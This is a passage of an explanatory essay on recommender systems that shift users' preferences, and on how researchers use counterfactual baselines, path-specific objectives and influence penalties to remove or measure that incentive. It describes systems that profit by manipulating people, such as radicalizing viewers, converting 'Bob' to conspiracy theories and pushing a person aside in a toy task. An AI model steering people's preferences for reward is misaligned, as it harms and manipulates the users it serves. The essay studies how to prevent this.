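| Population's average trajectory under the baseline | Open, unless the system chose at random with recorded odds and could have done what the baseline does | Identified at the times measured, if the trial starts on users' first day | Identified if the trial starts on the first day and randomizes every action the baseline uses; long periods need further assumptions in practice | Identified, as in the trial |
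| Average for people with given recorded traits | Open, with the same exception | Identified, on the same condition | Identified, on the same conditions | Identified, including for people who would or would not choose the system |
| Future of an existing user under a new policy | Open, with the same exception | Average forecast identified for users with the same log; effect on her bounded | Average forecast identified if the trial randomizes every action the policy uses; effect on her bounded | Average forecast identified; effect on her bounded, often more narrowly |
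| One user's past, replayed from the first day | Open | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded, often more narrowly; identified only in special cases |

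## Training a system against an uncertain baseline

A company may learn from a trial only that its recommender gave between 20% and 60% of users a taste for political video. It can then do little more than guess what any one user would have preferred without the system. Even if the guess is wrong, the company can use it as a baseline to remove the system's incentive to change preferences, as long as the system's actions can't affect that baseline. But to measure or penalize the system's influence, the company needs the correct baseline.

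### Removing an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which a system has when it can use some variable as a means to reward. Suppose a system already chooses the best actions for its objective, and we change only the user's preferences, setting them to what they would have been under some other action. If this changes the expected reward no matter which of the best policies the system follows, the system has an instrumental control incentive over her preferences.

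It has been proved that a system can have an incentive to influence a user's preferences only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the system's action to those preferences and on to the reward. An ordinary video recommender has this path, because the videos it shows affect what the user likes, and what the user likes affects their clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues use this result to argue that their path-specific objective removes the incentive. The argument has four steps:

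1. A system that maximizes an objective has the incentives in that objective's causal diagram, which can differ from the diagram of the real world.
2. An incentive to control preferences requires a path from the action through preferences to the score.
3. The path-specific objective scores every action using preferences that the designer fills in, and the action can't affect what the designer fills in.
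4. The diagram of the objective therefore has no such path, and the system has no such incentive.

The argument does not require the filled-in preferences to be accurate. If a designer filled in a stranger's preferences, the system would serve the user badly, but it would still gain nothing by changing her preferences.

In practice, a designer can easily let the system's action affect its score through the user's preferences by accident. A user's clicks depend on her real preferences, so a company can't use them as the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of her preferences. The system would still look for videos she likes, because those raise the predicted clicks.

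However, Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of earlier posts. If the model learned from people who clicked on a sixth angry video because the first five had made them angry, it would predict many clicks for a run of six, and the system would learn to show such runs. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. The predictions can be wrong about the user's tastes, as long as the errors don't reward the system for changing those tastes.

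The designer also has to know the causal diagram. If the system can affect the filled-in preferences through a path missing from the diagram, the proof doesn't apply.

### A person on the short route

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short route, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
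|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short route | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. The short route is then worth 0 even after a push, so the agent takes the long route for a reward of 1.

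Suppose the designer fills in the wrong position and assumes that the person is already in the river. The agent expects a reward of 10 from the short route, tries it, finds it blocked and gets nothing, so the wrong baseline has made it useless. It gains nothing by pushing him, because its objective already treats the route as clear, but the objective doesn't give it a reason to avoid pushing him either.

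Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by accident, and then deliberately takes the short route, since the person is now in the river. Its average reward is 1.43. If we subtract 11 for every push, it scores 0.9, while the standard agent scores −1. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want agents to adapt like this. A recommender that did so would serve its users' current tastes, including any it had given them by accident.

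In such a simple world, the designer could just penalize pushing, but they can't do that for a delicate state such as a user's preferences.

### Three baselines in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the objective on simulated users, in an environment from a 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The environment has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender picks an article type for each user who visits, and the user clicks with a probability equal to her interest in that type. Users who click come back more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the type they were shown.

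The researchers trained a population of recommenders for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, they replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection favors recommenders whose users have become more predictable, so it creates an incentive to change users' preferences. To remove that incentive, the researchers scored the recommenders using filled-in preferences. They tried the three kinds of baseline described earlier: preferences frozen at the start, preferences under a random recommender, and an assumed rule for how tastes drift.

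Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random-recommender baseline slightly ahead. None noticeably reduced recommendation accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. They also left the growth in users' loyalty almost unchanged. The researchers intended this because they considered it acceptable for a platform to earn loyalty with good service.

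The three baselines use different preferences, so their similar results support the claim that a baseline can weaken the incentive without being accurate. But preferences still drifted under all three, as they did under a random policy. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows the simulated users the same topic, so it changes their preferences faster than a random one does, whatever its incentives.

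An earlier method, which moved recommenders between groups of users at every step, had this problem. It slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, and that accuracy led to more drift later.

### Stability

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even when others try to influence them from many directions.

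They also describe how stability could fail. Suppose the videos that most interest our user, given her current views, would also radicalize her. A system with no incentive to change her views would still show her these videos because they interest her, and they would radicalize her.

One such case is enough to show that preferences aren't stable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem. Stability depends on how people respond to what they see, so a company would have to test it on people. It could train a recommender with the path-specific objective and compare its users to people on a baseline. The company therefore needs real baseline data to show that the system is safe, even though it didn't need such data to remove the incentive. A randomized trial can supply the data, but only as averages, which could hide harm to some users.

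The experiment on X raises some doubt about political beliefs, since switching to the algorithmic feed changed some users' opinions within seven weeks. But the experiment didn't test a system without the incentive, and a change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined incentives more broadly, so that side effects like these count. On their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. The recommender that radicalizes our user by showing her what interests her could have an incentive in this sense but not in Everitt and colleagues' sense. When a company says its system has no incentive to change its users, we need to know which definition it means.

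### Penalizing influence

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty that scores each video a user picks by adding up how much she values it now, how much she would have valued it with her original preferences, and how much she would have valued it with the preferences she would have developed under a random recommender. The system can still gain by changing what she likes, but its score is lower if she would have disliked the result with her original preferences or with those she would have developed under the random recommender.

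In training with access to the true simulated users, this penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the videos, judged by users' original preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the total of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalty applied to some of the system's influence, and its size depended on the baseline.

Suppose a company measures tastes on a 100-point scale and penalizes its recommender for every point of change the recommender seems to have caused, but uses the wrong baselines. It estimates the baseline for political video from people who already use the recommender. For chess, it assumes tastes would have stayed at their first-day level, although many of the users are learning chess at school.

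| | Political video | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Taste after a year with the system | 70 | 70 |
| True taste without the system | 45 | 65 |
| Company's estimate of taste without the system | 65 | 20 |
| Change the system caused | 25 | 5 |
| Change the company charges for | 5 | 50 |

Training leaves most of its political influence unpenalized but heavily penalizes the system for chess lessons that barely affected anyone's taste. Further training would favor political videos over chess.

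Carroll and colleagues expect some errors of the second kind, and say we wouldn't want a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

Training could make errors in the baseline more harmful, because it searches for policies with high scores and may find some whose influence the estimate misses. This didn't happen with the penalized recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained on their learned model of users. Its total estimated with the model was 15.15, and its true total was 15.52. The model's large errors described earlier were for the unpenalized recommenders.

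### Deciding with a range

Suppose the company accepts that it has only a range. In the 60/40 trial, between 20% and 60% of users have the political taste only because of the recommender. The recommender earns $10 per user each year and the baseline earns $5. The company decides to subtract $10 from a system's earnings for every user who has the taste only because of that system. The baseline can't cause any change relative to itself, so nothing is subtracted from its $5.

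| | If the recommender changed 20% | If the recommender changed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | $8 | $4 |
| Baseline | $5 | $5 |

Two companies can have the same data and the same view of how bad it is to change someone's taste, and still decide differently. A lenient company uses the low end of the range and launches the recommender, while a cautious one uses the high end and keeps the baseline.

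A company still makes this choice if it penalizes the system for the difference between the two groups' averages, which the trial identifies exactly. That difference is 20 points, so the company would be choosing the lenient end without saying so. It would apply no penalty if the system pushed some people toward politics and put equally many others off.

The cautious rule has a problem too, because it can reject a recommender mostly for effects that the trial can't rule out. Suppose a milder recommender earns $7 and leaves 42% of users with the taste, compared with 40% on the baseline. The trial's results are then consistent with anywhere from 2% to 42% of users having the taste only because of the system. At the high end, this recommender scores $2.80, so the cautious company rejects it even though the share of users with the taste rose by only two percentage points.

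Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss from being wrong. If the company launches the original recommender and the true figure is 60%, it ends up $1 worse off than with the baseline. If it keeps the baseline and the true figure is 20%, it gives up $3, so under this rule it would launch.

More data can sometimes settle the decision without determining the exact quantity. In the last section, adding people's own choices to the same trial narrowed the range of possible answers, which becomes 20% to 45% when averaged over everyone. Even at 45%, the recommender scores $5.50, so the lenient and cautious companies would both launch it.

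The decision also depends on the size of the charge, which no trial can determine. With the original range, both companies would launch the recommender if the charge were below about $8.30 per changed user and reject it if the charge were above $25. They would disagree only if the charge fell between those amounts.

### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They assume in their models that the designer knows exactly how preferences respond to every action, so identification isn't a problem. They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

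In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the system gets a reward of −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. Without the system, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. A system that uses the correct baseline, the preferences he would have had without it, therefore pushes him to become a poet, which makes him miserable and changes what he wants.

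| Objective | How it judges the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | By the preferences she starts with | She may be unable to change her mind, or may end up like Derek |
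| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had under inaction | The system can't help her improve on those preferences, and Derek's problem remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current preferences, but only if they develop as they would under inaction | Often only inaction, or something close to it, qualifies |
| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one step ahead | The system may use clickbait, and it can't plan |
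| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set, and serving it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last objective also rules out a policy if another qualifying policy is better by one set of preferences and worse by none. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect ParetoUD to often recommend inaction in real situations too. They would instead let the system influence people within limits that someone would still have to set, such as how far it may shift their preferences or how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and their values.

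The examples prove only that each objective can fail in some settings. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people already help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self's preferences count when someone changes.

### Missing facts and questions of value

Better identification would fix the errors in the table of political and chess tastes. With accurate baselines, the company would penalize 25 points of political influence and 5 points of chess influence. Better identification would also help the company test whether preferences are stable, and could narrow a range that makes a cautious company reject a harmless recommender.

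Knowing how preferences would have changed without the system wouldn't fix the failures of the eight objectives, because those failures arise even when the designer knows everything about how preferences change. The objectives that refer to inaction use only the distribution of preferences under inaction, not any individual's counterfactual history. A trial could in principle supply that distribution if researchers could measure preferences.

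If the chess players would never have played chess without the app, their true baseline would be 20, and a penalty for 50 points of influence would be accurate. Whether the company should penalize the system for teaching people to enjoy chess is a question of value. So is whether Derek's ambition should outweigh his later unhappiness. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding which parts of a person's life count as delicate is also a question of value.

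A company can be too cautious about the milder recommender for two reasons. It may reject the recommender because it might have changed 42% of users, in which case better data could show that it changed only 5%. It may also reject the recommender because some version of a user would object to it, and better data may only confirm that she would.
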